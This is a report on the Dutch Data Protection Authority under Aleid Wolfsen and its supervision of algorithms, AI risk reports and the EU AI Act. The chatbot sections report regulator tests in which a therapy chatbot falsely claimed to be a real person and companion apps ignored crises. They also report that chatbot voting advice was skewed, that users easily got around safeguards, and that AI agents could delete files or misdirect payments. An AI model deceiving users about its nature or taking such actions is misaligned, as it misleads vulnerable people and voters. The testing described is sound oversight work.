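# Aleid Wolfsen and the Dutch Data Protection Authority's supervision of algorithms and AI

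## How the Dutch privacy regulator came to supervise algorithms, 2016 to 2023

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), or Dutch Data Protection Authority, is the country's independent regulator of the use of personal data. Aleid Wolfsen chaired it from August 2016 to 31 July 2026. In January 2023 the AP also became the national coordinating supervisor of algorithms and artificial intelligence (AI). In that role it looks for risks across all sectors and helps other Dutch regulators align their work. The role grew out of a scandal over childcare benefits, in which the tax authority had used nationality to select parents for fraud checks.

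According to Wolfsen's official biography, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Mr. A. Wolfsen*, he worked at the prosecutor's office and the district court in Zwolle from 1979 to 1994 and took a law degree on the side. He became a judge in Amsterdam in 1998 and then vice-president of the Haarlem court. He was a Labour Party member of the lower house of parliament from 2002 to 2008 and mayor of Utrecht from 2008 to 2014.

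Wolfsen took over a regulator with about 75 posts, a number that had barely changed in almost ten years. In testimony to a parliamentary inquiry, printed in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een openbaar verhoor* (2023), he later described it as expert, small and rather neglected by politicians. He said its staff felt powerless because ministries listened politely to their advice and then did little with it.

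### Algorithms, AI systems and the GDPR

The Dutch interior ministry uses the national audit office's definition of an algorithm, which is a set of rules and instructions that a computer follows to solve a problem or answer a question. This definition is so wide that, strictly speaking, it includes a pivot table in a spreadsheet, as Nas and Ouburg (2022) pointed out in *Inrichting algoritmetoezicht*. The term "AI system" is narrower and covers only systems that work with some autonomy and infer from their input how to produce predictions, recommendations, content or decisions.

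The AI Act is the EU regulation that bans some uses of AI and sets requirements for others according to their risk. The requirements are strict for "high-risk systems", such as those used in recruitment. EU lawmakers were still negotiating the act when the AP got its new role.

The AP's main powers come from an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since May 2018. Anyone who processes personal data must have a legal ground, such as consent, a contract or a statute, and a definite purpose. They must also use no more data than necessary and keep it accurate and secure. When an organisation breaks these rules, the AP can impose a fine or an order backed by penalty payments, or end the breach itself. It can also enter premises and demand documents. The same rules and powers apply when an algorithm processes the data.

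Article 22 deals directly with automation. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects for them. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and laws that contain safeguards. It is less clear how the article applies to selection models, the algorithms that pick people or files for closer checking, because an official usually takes the final decision. The AP still considers the article relevant to them. In August 2025 it asked the tax authority to plan tests of its selection tools against Article 22 and other rules, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie en het voorkomen van discriminatie* (2025).

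### The child benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays part of parents' childcare costs, and a branch of the tax authority handles the applications. For years that branch treated parents as fraudsters on weak grounds and reclaimed large sums from them. The first victims to testify to the parliamentary inquiry had to pay €125,000, though they had committed no fraud. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021.

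The tax authority used a model built in 2013, which it called its risk classification model, to pick out applications for an official to examine. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch national, although parents do not need Dutch nationality to receive the benefit. Officials also took nationality into account in the searches they ran to judge how serious a report of possible fraud was. The AP could not work out how much nationality counted in these searches, because the tax authority had kept so few records.

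Wolfsen told the inquiry why he considered this worse than ordinary prejudice. The official who receives a file does not know why the model selected it, and neither does the objections committee or the judge. Because they all treat the selection as neutral, the system, in his phrase, launders the discrimination, and the parent has nothing to argue against.

The AP published its investigation on 17 July 2020. The penalty took almost another year and a half, and a spokesman told the trade paper Computable that the AP was too short of staff to meet its own deadline. In its decision, addressed to the finance minister, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that the benefits branch had acted without a lawful ground in three ways:

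- It kept the second nationality of Dutch citizens on file, at least from January 2016 to June 2020. It should have erased these data in January 2014.
- It used applicants' nationality as an indicator in the selection model, at least from March 2016 to October 2018.
- It used applicants' nationality to look for organised fraud, at least from January 2016 to February 2019.

The AP called the second and third practices discriminatory and raised the fines for both because of this. The fines totalled €2.75 million. *Tijdlijn 5 jaar AVG* (2023), a chronology by the law firm Holla, dates the announcement to 7 December 2021. Wolfsen thought the case showed that using data unlawfully in an algorithm can violate people's right not to be discriminated against, according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*.

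The regulator issued a larger fine of €3.7 million on 12 April 2022 for the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), the tax authority's internal blacklist. The FSV held suspicions, tips and requests for information about 244,273 people, including more than 7,000 parents from the benefits scandal, and the tax authority had no legal basis for it. More than 5,000 employees had access in February 2020. Nobody systematically checked whether entries were true, and nobody removed people who turned out to be innocent. Officials could export the list to a spreadsheet and pass it on, and the tax authority does not know where the copies went.

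The FSV was a register and did not itself calculate anything. Much of the harm that people blamed on "algorithms" in these years came from careless data handling, which the GDPR already covered.

### What the AP knew, and when

On 5 October 2023, Wolfsen testified under oath about the AP's part in the benefits affair. He said the case began in 2017 with a woman who suspected that the tax authority was interested in her because of her second nationality, but could not prove it. The tax authority told the AP that it did not hold second nationalities and therefore could not use them, and the AP at first concluded that nothing was wrong. The woman objected, an experienced member of staff told Wolfsen that it felt wrong, and by then the national ombudsman had also looked into the affair, so the AP started an investigation in 2018. Its inspectors searched the tax authority's systems and found the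 second nationality of about 1.4 million people. Wolfsen said there would have been no investigation if the woman had not come forward.

The AP learned of the FSV from news reports by *Trouw* and RTL in February 2020. In 2023 Wolfsen again read in the news about a third system, the Risk Analysis Model, which should have gone offline in 2018 and which thousands of tax officials could use. The AP had learned of the first system from a tip, and it found none of the three through its own inspections.

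Two members of the committee, Thierry Aartsen and Michiel van Nispen, pressed him on this. Wolfsen said the AP had "barely" used its power to fine in the field of social security fraud; it had put its effort into explaining the new law first and had started to enforce it later. He called the number of investigations the AP had done on its own initiative "completely insufficient". From 2017 to 2023 the AP received fewer than 200 complaints about the tax authority and the social security bodies together, and hardly any of them mentioned discrimination. Asked why so few people had complained, Wolfsen said they had no idea what was happening to their data. He concluded that a regulator in this field cannot wait for complaints and has to look for problems itself.

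His main defence was that the AP had too few staff. By 2023 it had about 250 posts to handle some 20,000 reports of data leaks a year, 15,000 to 25,000 complaints and around 100 draft laws. The public could reach it by telephone for eight hours a week, and a complaint waited six to nine months before anyone started work on it. Studies done with outside consultants had estimated that the AP needed 600 to 700 posts and around €100 million.

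Understaffing explains much of this record. Wolfsen named it as a weakness and also thought that the AP had at times worded its advice too kindly or too generally, but he did not blame the law: "We do not lack powers." He said that the AP could have halted SyRI, a government system that linked databases to detect welfare fraud, but had lacked the people to do it. (Opponents of SyRI went to court instead, and won in February 2020.) Understaffing does not explain the AP's first response to the woman's complaint, when it had a specific suspicion in front of it and for a time accepted the tax authority's denial. Wolfsen told the inquiry that supervision of the tax authority had to become more intensive. The AP intensified it from the middle of 2024, according to its own *BSN in betalingskenmerken en vorderingsnummers* (2026).

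### The case for using the GDPR

Wolfsen and the AP had claimed a role in supervising algorithms well before the hearing. On 17 February 2020, as politicians were calling for such supervision, the AP published a statement, translated as the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Monitoring algorithms* (2020). It argued that the AP already supervised algorithms and AI that use personal data, because they process those data and the AP supervises such processing. It also argued that the GDPR supplied the tools. Under the GDPR, an organisation must keep a register of what it does with data. Before it uses an algorithm, it must usually assess the effect on people's privacy and explain why it needs this algorithm and these data. If it cannot reduce the risks enough, it must consult the AP before going ahead.

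Wolfsen argued from the rule of law that a person who receives an unfavourable decision has a right to reasons they can understand, because otherwise they cannot defend themselves and a judge cannot review the decision. He thought the line between a wonderful use of algorithms and a dangerous one could be "awfully" thin, and gave the example of turning away a customer because of a proven payment risk versus merely because of a profile.

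This argument is legally sound. In 2019 the consultants Hooghiemstra & Partners had likewise found no legal gaps in regulators' powers over government algorithms, and had advised against a separate supervisor for the time being. But the argument is weaker in practice, because the duty to consult the AP in advance, which should catch the riskiest systems, hardly worked. Nas and Ouburg report ten requests in 2021, of which the AP declined to take up eight and gave substantive advice on one. The argument also covers only algorithms that process personal data. An algorithm that uses group characteristics or estimates cybersecurity risks may do harm without falling under the GDPR.

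### A supervisor for €1 million

The coalition agreement of 15 December 2021 promised an "algorithm supervisor" that would guard against discrimination, arbitrariness and a lack of transparency, and assigned the money for it to the AP. What the supervisor would do was still open. The interior ministry commissioned the consultancy Privacy Company to set out the choices, and Sjoera Nas, who had worked at the AP for twelve years, and Sanne Ouburg delivered their paper on 5 December 2022. At least 22 Dutch regulators already dealt with algorithms in their own fields. The budget for 2023 was €1 million, enough for about six and a half full-time staff. Nas and Ouburg offered four options:

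- **Cooperation.** The supervisor supports the existing regulators, analyses the signals they receive and helps them to write joint guidance.
- **A public desk.** People report problems with algorithms, anonymously if they wish, and the desk refers them to the right regulator without handling the complaint itself.
- **Skills.** The supervisor takes stock of existing AI courses and develops training for regulators' staff.
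- **Public information.** It builds a website with a database of Dutch cases.

The desk would have been the most visible option, but it would have taken up most of the staff. A more basic difficulty, according to the paper, was that people seldom know that an algorithm caused their problem. Wolfsen later told the inquiry the same thing. Experts the ministry consulted in November 2022 feared adding another desk to a "jungle" of them. They preferred cooperation, and many thought that no single body could supervise all algorithms.

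Alexandra van Huffelen, the state secretary for digitalisation, followed them and set out the design on 22 December 2022 in *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2022). From January 2023 the AP would signal and analyse risks that cross sectors, improve cooperation between regulators, and bring about shared explanations of the rules. The first task led to the AP's periodic risk reports. The budget for the three tasks would rise to €2 million in 2024, €3 million in 2025 and €3.6 million a year from 2026. Separately, the AP received €2.61 million a year from 2023 to strengthen its existing GDPR supervision of algorithms, which in the first year was more than two and a half times the new money for the three tasks.

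The AP assigned the new work to a Department for the Coordination of Algorithmic Oversight (DCA). Wolfsen launched it with Van Huffelen and Franc Weerwind, the minister for legal protection. Computable used the name "algorithm watchdog" in its report on the launch.

### Does "algorithm regulator" fit?

When members of parliament asked what the AP could do, Van Huffelen answered in a February 2023 debate that it had enough powers and was not a watchdog without teeth. According to Computable, she pointed to the €2.75 million fine. A month later the MP Renske Leijten disagreed, writing in *Motie van het lid Leijten* (2023) that the AP was not an algorithm supervisor and would have to function as an "expertise centre".

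Van Huffelen's letter of 24 May 2023, the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2023), shows why both could be right. The DCA did not take over any other body's powers, and the AP had no deciding vote when regulators disagreed. If a hospital algorithm used patients' data, the AP and the health inspectorate would each keep their own powers and have to agree on how to enforce. The fines and orders she listed all came from data protection law. In 2023 the AP's work expanded to include algorithms that use no personal data. For these, it could collect signals, publish warnings and bring other regulators together.

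It could not make anyone answer its questions about them. Nas and Ouburg had seen this gap. They said that to do exploratory research, the new supervisor would need powers under general administrative law to demand information, inspect records and require cooperation. They also warned that amending the Dutch GDPR act would not be enough, because powers granted that way would not extend beyond the scope of the GDPR.

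"Algorithm regulator" therefore fits the AP where an algorithm processes personal data, as it did before 2023. For everything else, Leijten's description was more accurate. The name came from the government's coalition agreement, not the press, and implied more than the government had set up. In December 2022, Van Huffelen postponed the question of new powers, saying they would have to be based on the AI Act.

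## The risk reports and what they found, 2023 to 2026

The risk reports are the most visible result of the AP's coordinating role. The DCA writes them to warn organisations, politicians and the public about risks early enough to act. They cover any algorithm that can affect people or society, from a simple scoring rule to a large AI model. In the first edition, the *Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands* (2023), the DCA promised a report every six months.

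The DCA draws on other regulators' analyses, its own observations and many conversations. By the time the Dutch Data Protection Authority (AP) published the second edition of its *AI & Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands*, the DCA had spoken with more than 100 Dutch and international organisations. It still warned readers that the picture was incomplete in many respects and might contain errors. For algorithms that use no personal data, the AP depends on what organisations are willing to disclose.

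Some of the AP's evidence is weaker than it looks. The second edition of its risk report has a graph in which AI incidents worldwide rise roughly tenfold in a year. The OECD compiles that count from news articles, so it goes up when journalists write more about AI. The AP acknowledged that attention to generative AI (systems that produce text, images or video) probably explained part of the rise.

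### Six editions

The first edition came out in July 2023, just after the education minister stopped a fraud detection algorithm at DUO, the government agency for student finance. Journalists had investigated whether the algorithm discriminated. The AP saw the case as a sign that people were well aware of the risks, but that government bodies' internal controls could not yet be relied on. It advised organisations that doubted their own controls to be cautious with algorithms, and wanted public bodies to be required to register the risky ones. It did not expect the AI Act to solve everything, because the makers of many high-risk systems would assess their own products.

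In the winter of 2023/24, the AP cautiously estimated that the risks had grown over the past year, because generative AI was spreading faster than organisations were learning to control it. It called for a national master plan, which it compared to the Delta plan, the country's flood defence programme. The plan would cover human control, secure systems, organisations' grip on their own algorithms, national infrastructure and international standards.

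The third edition of the *AI & Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands* (2024), by the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), examined who oversees the government's own algorithms. Municipalities and other decentralised authorities use most of the public sector's AI systems, so the AP surveyed councillors and local audit offices. Three quarters of the councillors agreed that their council did not really discuss algorithms and AI. Fewer than one in ten audit offices had published any research on the subject in the past five years, and one respondent had €30,000 a year for all its investigations. Only 27 councillors and 35 audit offices responded, too few to represent the whole country.

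In a later position paper, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025) explained why councils should care about algorithms. Officials in fields such as welfare have some freedom in how they apply the rules. As algorithms determine more of how the rules are applied, their developers make choices that public bodies used to make.

The fourth edition appeared in February 2025. In its summary, *In het kort* (2025), the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) was fairly positive about the Dutch approach and urged the government to stick to it, but the AP still lacked an adequate view of risky applications and incidents. In the fifth edition, from the summer of 2025, the AP reported on plans for a regulatory sandbox, where developers can test AI systems under supervision. The sandbox was to start by August 2026, according to PPC Land's *Netherlands regulatory sandbox to launch by 2026 as EU clarifies AI rules*.

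The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) published the sixth edition, *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland*, in February 2026, with recruitment as its main theme. Some employers use game-like tests as a first filter, and outsiders cannot tell how some of these tests predict whether a person suits the job. In another online test, the employer sees more detailed results than the candidate, who has little chance of contesting them. The AP wants makers of recruitment systems to establish that a system helps find the most suitable candidate, that it does not discriminate, and that they can explain its output to the candidate.

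The same edition has a chapter on systemic risks, failures that spread through connected systems. Automated trading in financial markets is one example. The AP recommended stress tests to find weak points before a real disruption occurs.

No seventh edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026, although one was due in the summer under the half-yearly schedule. The AP published narrower findings that autumn, after Wolfsen had left. In October it pointed to possible risks at debt collection agencies, which increasingly use algorithms and AI. These tools speed up the work but can cause errors, according to Drimble's *AP ziet mogelijke risico's bij inzet van AI door incassobureaus* (2026). In November the AP and the consumer regulator ACM reported that customer service chatbots often serve customers poorly, according to Drimble's *ACM* (2026).

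### Checking a selection model with a random sample

In edition 3, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens made the most practical proposal in the reports. It recommended that organisations using selection models, the kind of algorithm at issue in the childcare benefits scandal, consider adding a random sample, so that inspectors also examine some files the model did not choose. Inspectors who check only the model's choices learn nothing about the other files. The model can then seem to work because they find many errors in the files it picks, even though the rest may contain just as many.

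An invented example shows what this adds. A tax office has 100,000 files, and its model picks 1,000 of them. Inspectors find errors in 100 of these, or 10%. They also examine 1,000 files at random and find errors in 80, or 8%. The model appears to be 2 percentage points better than chance. The 95% margin of error on that difference is

1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 1,000 + 0.08 × 0.92 / 1,000) ≈ 0.025,

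or about 2.5 points. The true difference could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.5 and +4.5 points, so the office has not shown that the model helps. It has not shown that the model is useless either. With about 1,600 files in each group, the same difference would just exceed the margin.

The sample can also reveal unfairness, which the AP illustrated with a fictitious travel insurer. People of nationality Y submit 95% of the claims that the insurer's algorithm selects, but are involved in only 15% of the fraud that inspectors find in the random sample. The algorithm seems to put far too much emphasis on them, and the insurer could not have known this from the selected claims alone.

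This check needs many files. In the invented tax example, the random sample contains 80 files with errors. If a minority makes up a tenth of the population and makes errors as often as everyone else, only about eight of those files belong to its members, and an office can conclude very little from eight files. The AP accepted that the sample must be large enough to serve as a reference but did not recommend a fixed percentage.

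Removing nationality from the model does not solve the problem. If migration background influences where people go on holiday, an algorithm that uses the destination may discriminate even when the insurer does not record background and its data are accurate. Retraining can make the problem worse, because inspectors who more often check claims from one country find more fraud there, and the next version of the model then selects claims from that country even more often. Including randomly selected files gives the model some data that its earlier selections did not shape.

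Another benefit of including randomly selected files is that inspectors have to think for themselves. People tend to trust a computer's choice, and an official who knows that a model has flagged a file may start from suspicion, a problem Wolfsen had described to the parliamentary inquiry. If the official cannot tell which files were chosen at random, selection no longer counts as evidence against the person.

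Random sampling burdens people whom nobody suspects. In the invented example, 920 of the 1,000 random files are correct. Checking those people is acceptable on paper, but much less so through a home visit, and the AP noted that a random sample does not by itself justify searching someone's house.

To test for discrimination by origin, an organisation also needs to know people's origin, and the GDPR forbids using such sensitive data unless an exception applies. According to *Belastingdienst mag bijzondere gegevens gebruiken voor discriminatiecontrole* (Monterie, 2026), the AP later told the finance ministry in a letter that the tax authority may, in exceptional cases, use sensitive data to check for discrimination.

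### What the government registers

These checks can start only once someone knows that an algorithm exists. The Netherlands has a public algorithm register for government bodies, and the AP has asked for compulsory registration since its first report. In July 2023 it wanted the government to identify its high-risk algorithms by the first half of 2024. In February 2026 it was still asking for registration to be made compulsory quickly.

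The ministries' own inventory listed 370 algorithms, while the register held 199 and later 232, still less than two thirds of that total. The tax authority alone has more than one hundred selection models, and as late as August 2025 the AP had to ask it to plan tests of them.

The cabinet was slow to respond to the reports. In April 2025, parliament's committee on digital affairs had to ask for a reaction to the February edition. The state secretary at the Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations replied by letter on 21 August, more than six months after the report, and thanked the AP for its insights on behalf of the cabinet, which was by then a caretaker cabinet.

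### Chatbots as friends, helpers and voting advisers

From 2024 on, the AP also tested products that people use at home. For edition 4, it tried nine chatbot apps that offer friendship or therapy, checking whether they were open about being AI and how they responded to mental health problems and crises. It found that they hardly ever referred users in crisis to official sources of help. In one conversation in October 2024, a chatbot playing a therapist replied that it was a "100% real live person".

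A year later the AP concluded that children and young people still had too little protection. More of them were turning to chatbots for company and emotional advice. Vulnerable children used them relatively often and were less able to judge the risks. Providers had taken some measures, but the AP found that users could often get around them easily.

The AP published its best-known test on 21 October 2025, eight days before the parliamentary election. It used statements from two established voting aids, Kieskompas and StemWijzer, to build profiles that matched the positions of different parties. It then gave these profiles to four chatbots, asked each for a top three of parties, and checked whether the advice fitted the party behind the profile. The chatbots included ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, according to DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025).

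The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025) found that the chatbots put one of the same two parties first in more than 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in over 80%. DutchNews.nl reported that the far-right PVV came first in 30% of cases and the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA in 25%. The AP described a vacuum cleaner effect in which right-wing profiles mostly ended up with the PVV and left-wing ones with GroenLinks-PvdA, while the chatbots almost never recommended parties in the centre.

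Reuters' *Dutch watchdog warns voters against using AI chatbots ahead of election* (2025) compared the 56% with opinion polls, in which the two parties had 20% and 16%. This comparison probably understates the distortion. The AP's profiles represented parties, not voters, so the right benchmark is the two parties' share of the profiles. If each of the 15 parties in parliament had the same number of profiles, a perfectly accurate chatbot would have put one of the two first in about 13% of cases.

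Real voters often agree with several parties, and many would ask a chatbot a loose question instead of entering their views on a list of statements, so the test cannot show how often chatbots mislead them or whether anyone voted differently as a result. It also cannot show why a chatbot favours a party, which the AP considers impossible to trace. But a profile that closely follows one party's positions should be easy to match to that party, and the chatbots regularly got it wrong.

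It is uncertain how many voters this affects. In survey figures from the University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025), 17.2% of people aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to ask AI for voting advice, compared with 5.9% of those aged 55 and over.

Euronews (2025) reported that the AP wanted chatbots to refuse requests for voting advice, as they do when someone asks how to make a weapon. Providers had said they were taking measures to stop chatbots from giving such advice, but the AP found that these often failed. The interior ministry began talks with the large providers. The ministry had no means of banning or regulating AI voting aids, according to an internal memo, the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Beantwoording Kamervragen Bikker (ChristenUnie) over het bericht dat AI-gegenereerde stemhulpen kiezers misleiden* (2026). On 12 March 2026,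 before the municipal elections, the AP published a second study, which warned that chatbots ignored local parties, according to NL Times' *voting aid*.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) worried that AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking a trip or making a payment, could go beyond a chatbot's wrong answers and delete files or send money to the wrong person. In edition 6 of its risk report, it advised organisations to limit each agent to one specific task and restrict the data it can reach. It also advised them to check the whole system when several agents work together, because parts that are safe on their own can still interact in unexpected ways. Early in 2026 the AP had warned about the security of OpenClaw, an agent that was quickly becoming popular.

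### Rating Dutch control of AI

Since February 2025 the AP has rated nine aspects of how well the Netherlands controls algorithms and AI. The four possible ratings are "on course", "needs attention", "needs more attention" and "insufficient progress".

| Aspect | February 2025 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grip on the pace of the technology | Needs more attention | Needs more attention | Needs more attention |
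| Understanding and control of new risks | Needs more attention | Needs more attention | Needs more attention |
| National AI ecosystem | Needs attention | Needs attention | On course |
| Public trust, attention and knowledge | On course | On course | On course |
| Rules and powers for supervision | On course | Needs attention | Insufficient progress |
| Usable technical standards | Insufficient progress | Needs more attention | Insufficient progress |
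| Registration and transparency | Needs more attention | Insufficient progress | Insufficient progress |
| Sight of incidents and lessons learned | Insufficient progress | Insufficient progress | Insufficient progress |
| Governance, risk management and audits | Needs more attention | Needs more attention | Needs more attention |

The number of aspects with the lowest rating rose from two in the summer of 2025 to four the following winter. The AP explains each rating in a sentence or two and gives no thresholds between ratings, so the table records judgements, not measurements. Those judgements can be loose. For example, the AP called public trust "fragile" but still rated it "on course" because attention to algorithms and control of the risks were developing well.

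The rating for supervisory powers fell furthest, from the best to the worst within a year. The AP had an interest in this, because it was waiting for some of those powers itself. But the facts support the lower rating, since EU countries had to name their AI Act supervisors by August 2025 and the Netherlands still had not done so in February 2026.

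## Carrying out the EU AI Act in the Netherlands, 2023 to 2026

The Netherlands was late in naming its AI Act supervisors partly by choice. The junior minister responsible, the Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat (2026), wrote to parliament on 20 April 2026 that the cabinet wanted to design the supervision carefully and accepted that the Dutch law would probably miss the EU's deadline. The AI Act applies directly in every member state, so companies must obey it even where no national regulator can enforce it yet.

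### What the AI Act requires of a member state

The European Commission supervises general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. Each country must name one or more market surveillance authorities to supervise almost everything else. These regulators check AI systems and the organisations that make or use them, and one of them serves as the central contact point. Each country must also appoint authorities to approve the outside bodies that certify some high-risk systems, and publish a list of the authorities that protect fundamental rights. The Dutch government published its list in autumn 2024.

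The supervisors need powers to investigate and to fine. The maximum fine for a prohibited practice is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For most other breaches it is €15 million or 3%. The act also requires a regulatory sandbox, in which regulators help developers work out how the rules apply to a new system before they sell it.

The main parts of the act apply from different dates:

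- **2 February 2025:** the bans on practices such as manipulative AI and the untargeted scraping of facial images, and a duty on organisations to make sure their staff know enough about AI ("AI literacy").
- **2 August 2025:** the rules for general-purpose models. Countries also had to name their supervisors by this date.
- **2 August 2026:** the transparency rules, under which people must be able to tell, for example, that they are talking to a chatbot. The Commission began enforcing the act on the same day, as Monterie (2026), in *Wat je moet weten van de AI Act en de nieuwe transparantie-eisen*, reported.
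- **2 December 2027:** the requirements for high-risk uses such as recruitment, education and benefits.
- **2 August 2028:** the requirements for high-risk AI in products that already need an outside inspection, such as certain machines and medical devices.

The Digital Omnibus, the EU amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, moved the last two dates, which had been 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. The original timetable, printed in the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Bouwen aan de waardengedreven inzet van AI-systemen* (2024), gave government bodies the most time, until August 2030, for AI they were already using. An old selection model at a municipality could therefore be among the last systems to come under the requirements.

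### Who should supervise what

The cabinet asked the DCA, the AP's algorithm department, to draw up a plan with the Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur (RDI), the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure. The RDI, part of the economics ministry, oversees telecom networks, among other things. The two gave interim advice in November 2023 and May 2024 and final advice on 7 November 2024. They worked with twenty other regulators, according to Computable.

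In their final advice, *3e advies toezichtsstructuur AI-verordening* (2024), the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens and the Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur (RDI) said they wanted to solve the act's complexity among regulators and not pass it on to the organisations they supervise. This was fairly easy for products, because the regulator that already checks toys, for example, would also check the AI in them. The RDI would coordinate and take on cases that no other regulator covered.

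Supervision was harder to assign for sensitive uses such as education and recruitment. The regulators advised against giving each use to its own sector's inspectorate. The AI Act works like product law, so a supervisor has to follow a system from its maker to its user. An education inspectorate knows schools but has little experience with the companies that sell them software. The regulators therefore recommended that the AP, the RDI, the transport inspectorate ILT, the central bank DNB and the financial conduct regulator AFM supervise these uses and the bans. Sector inspectorates would help set priorities and report risks. The regulators also set the condition that nobody could take on new tasks without enough money and staff.

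The cabinet adopted most of this in its draft implementing act, which it put out for a six-week consultation on 20 April 2026. The draft and the accompanying letter name ten supervisors:

| Area | Proposed supervisor |
|---|---|
| Recruitment, education, public benefits, biometrics, emergency services, policing, migration, elections | AP |
| Critical infrastructure | RDI or ILT |
| Credit scores, pricing of health and life insurance | AFM and DNB for financial services, AP for the rest |
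| AI in the courts | Procurator general at the Supreme Court; chair of the Council of State's judicial division |
| AI in regulated products | RDI, ILT and the food and consumer product, labour, and healthcare inspectorates |
| Prohibited practices and transparency | Mainly the AP, with a share for the financial regulators |

The AP would thus supervise most high-risk uses. The RDI would be the central contact point, and together the AP and RDI would coordinate the other supervisors. The legal text names the economics minister where the letter names the RDI, because the RDI's officials work for the minister. The draft adds no national requirements for companies. Conventus Law described its stated aim as "pure and low-burden" implementation.

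The cabinet also wants to separate AI Act supervision from privacy supervision within the AP. Under the draft *Uitvoeringswet verordening artificiële intelligentie*, one board member other than the chair would be responsible for the AI Act, with separate staff, and the AP could not take decisions under the Act without that member's vote. The separation would presumably stop the AP from treating every AI question as a privacy question, but it could also lead two parts of the AP to judge the same system differently. The economics minister could set policy rules for how the AP runs its part of the sandbox and cooperates with others, but not for its work on sensitive systems such as those used by the police.

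The letter gives DNB a share in supervising transparency at financial institutions, but the draft text does not. The AFM wanted both financial regulators to supervise the bans and the high-risk rules, each within its own role, and warned of legal flaws that could obstruct supervision.

Members of parliament worried more about having ten supervisors. In the Vaste commissie voor Digitale Zaken's *Inbreng verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2026), the party JA21 asked how the AP and the RDI could compel the others to coordinate, and who would lead when powers overlapped. The draft relies on written agreements, in which the supervisors must agree to interpret the act's terms as uniformly as possible. It gives neither coordinator a deciding vote, and the AP has not had one in the coordinating role it has held since 2023.

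### One recruitment system, several regulators

From December 2027, a company that sells a system for ranking job applicants must manage the system's risks, check the quality of its data and document how it works. The company may assess its own product, because the AI Act requires an outside certifier only for some high-risk systems, and recruitment systems are not among them.

The AP would supervise both the company and the bank. The AFM and DNB, the bank's usual regulators, would check its credit scoring but not its recruitment system. If a rejected applicant complained, AP inspectors could demand the documentation. They could also obtain access to the system under a false identity, to test how it treats applicants without alerting its maker. The AP could then order changes and impose a fine.

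The AP could exchange information with the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which deals with equal treatment. The labour inspectorate knows more than the AP about workplaces, so the cabinet expects the AP to make agreements with sector regulators like it. The AP's privacy staff would examine whether the bank and the company were allowed to use the applicants' data.

Only this last part of the arrangement works today, because it is based on the GDPR. For job sites, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) can also use the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms. In edition 6 of its risk report, the AP announced that it would assess whether job sites meet the act's transparency rules. It also admitted that the public has only a limited view of which recruitment systems are for sale and who uses them.

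### Where the implementing act stands

After the consultation, the draft had to go to the cabinet, then to the Council of State for advice, and then to both houses of parliament. The economics ministry's Directie Digitale Economie expected the cabinet to discuss it around the summer of 2026. In August the AP was still only the intended supervisor. The bill does not seem to have reached parliament by early December 2026, which leaves the AP without powers under the AI Act.

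Wolfsen welcomed the draft in an AP statement reprinted by Security Management, saying he was pleased that the cabinet had adopted the advice "almost fully". He also said the design made AI a matter of fundamental rights and supervision as well as innovation. The cabinet said it had "largely" adopted the advice, and the PRO party asked where it had not.

Funding may delay the bill longer than anything else. The state secretary wrote that the bill can go to parliament only when its costs are fully covered. In April the supervisors were still working out those costs, and the cabinet left open whether they would get extra money or have to shift funds from other work. PRO thought it unrealistic that the new supervision would not cost considerably more. The AP and the RDI had together received €3.1 million in 2024 to prepare, but the letter included no commitment for the years ahead. *Bezuiniging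 op AP verzwakt privacytoezicht* (Monterie, 2026) reports that the AP's total budget will fall by €3.1 million in 2027, to €56.8 million.

Meanwhile, nobody in the Netherlands can impose an AI Act fine for practices the Act has banned since February 2025. The AP can fine some of these practices under the GDPR. It used the GDPR to fine the American company Clearview AI for collecting people's biometric data without their consent, and the AI Act now bans the untargeted scraping of facial images to build facial recognition databases. But the GDPR does not cover a manipulative system that uses no personal data.

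The sandbox does not seem to have opened either. In October 2024 the AP was already working on a pilot with other regulators, and it asked for investment in a full version to follow. When the cabinet published its plan in April 2026, the liberal party VVD asked whether the Netherlands would meet the act's deadline, which was then August 2026.

Under the plan, all the supervisors would jointly run one sandbox covering all sectors, offering legal and technical advice. They would not provide computing power or data and could not suspend any rules. Each could limit how many developers it helps, so a supervisor with few staff could turn applicants away.

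### The argument over delay

In edition 6, published while the EU was still negotiating the Omnibus, the AP argued against pausing the act. It thought makers and users of AI would feel less urgency to control their systems if the requirements came later. Continued uncertainty could also make companies put off using AI, and it kept the AP from preparing its own work in time. Many organisations did not know how to classify their systems or what to document, and the AP asked the new cabinet for funding so that regulators could explain the rules. It also warned that weaker or later rules would put people's rights at risk.

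The AP said the act had started slowly because countries had not named supervisors, had not settled the funding, and did not have the necessary technical standards. These standards turn a broad requirement, such as good risk management, into steps an engineer can follow. The AP expected about ten standards, but only the one on quality management was far enough along for a consultation in autumn 2026.

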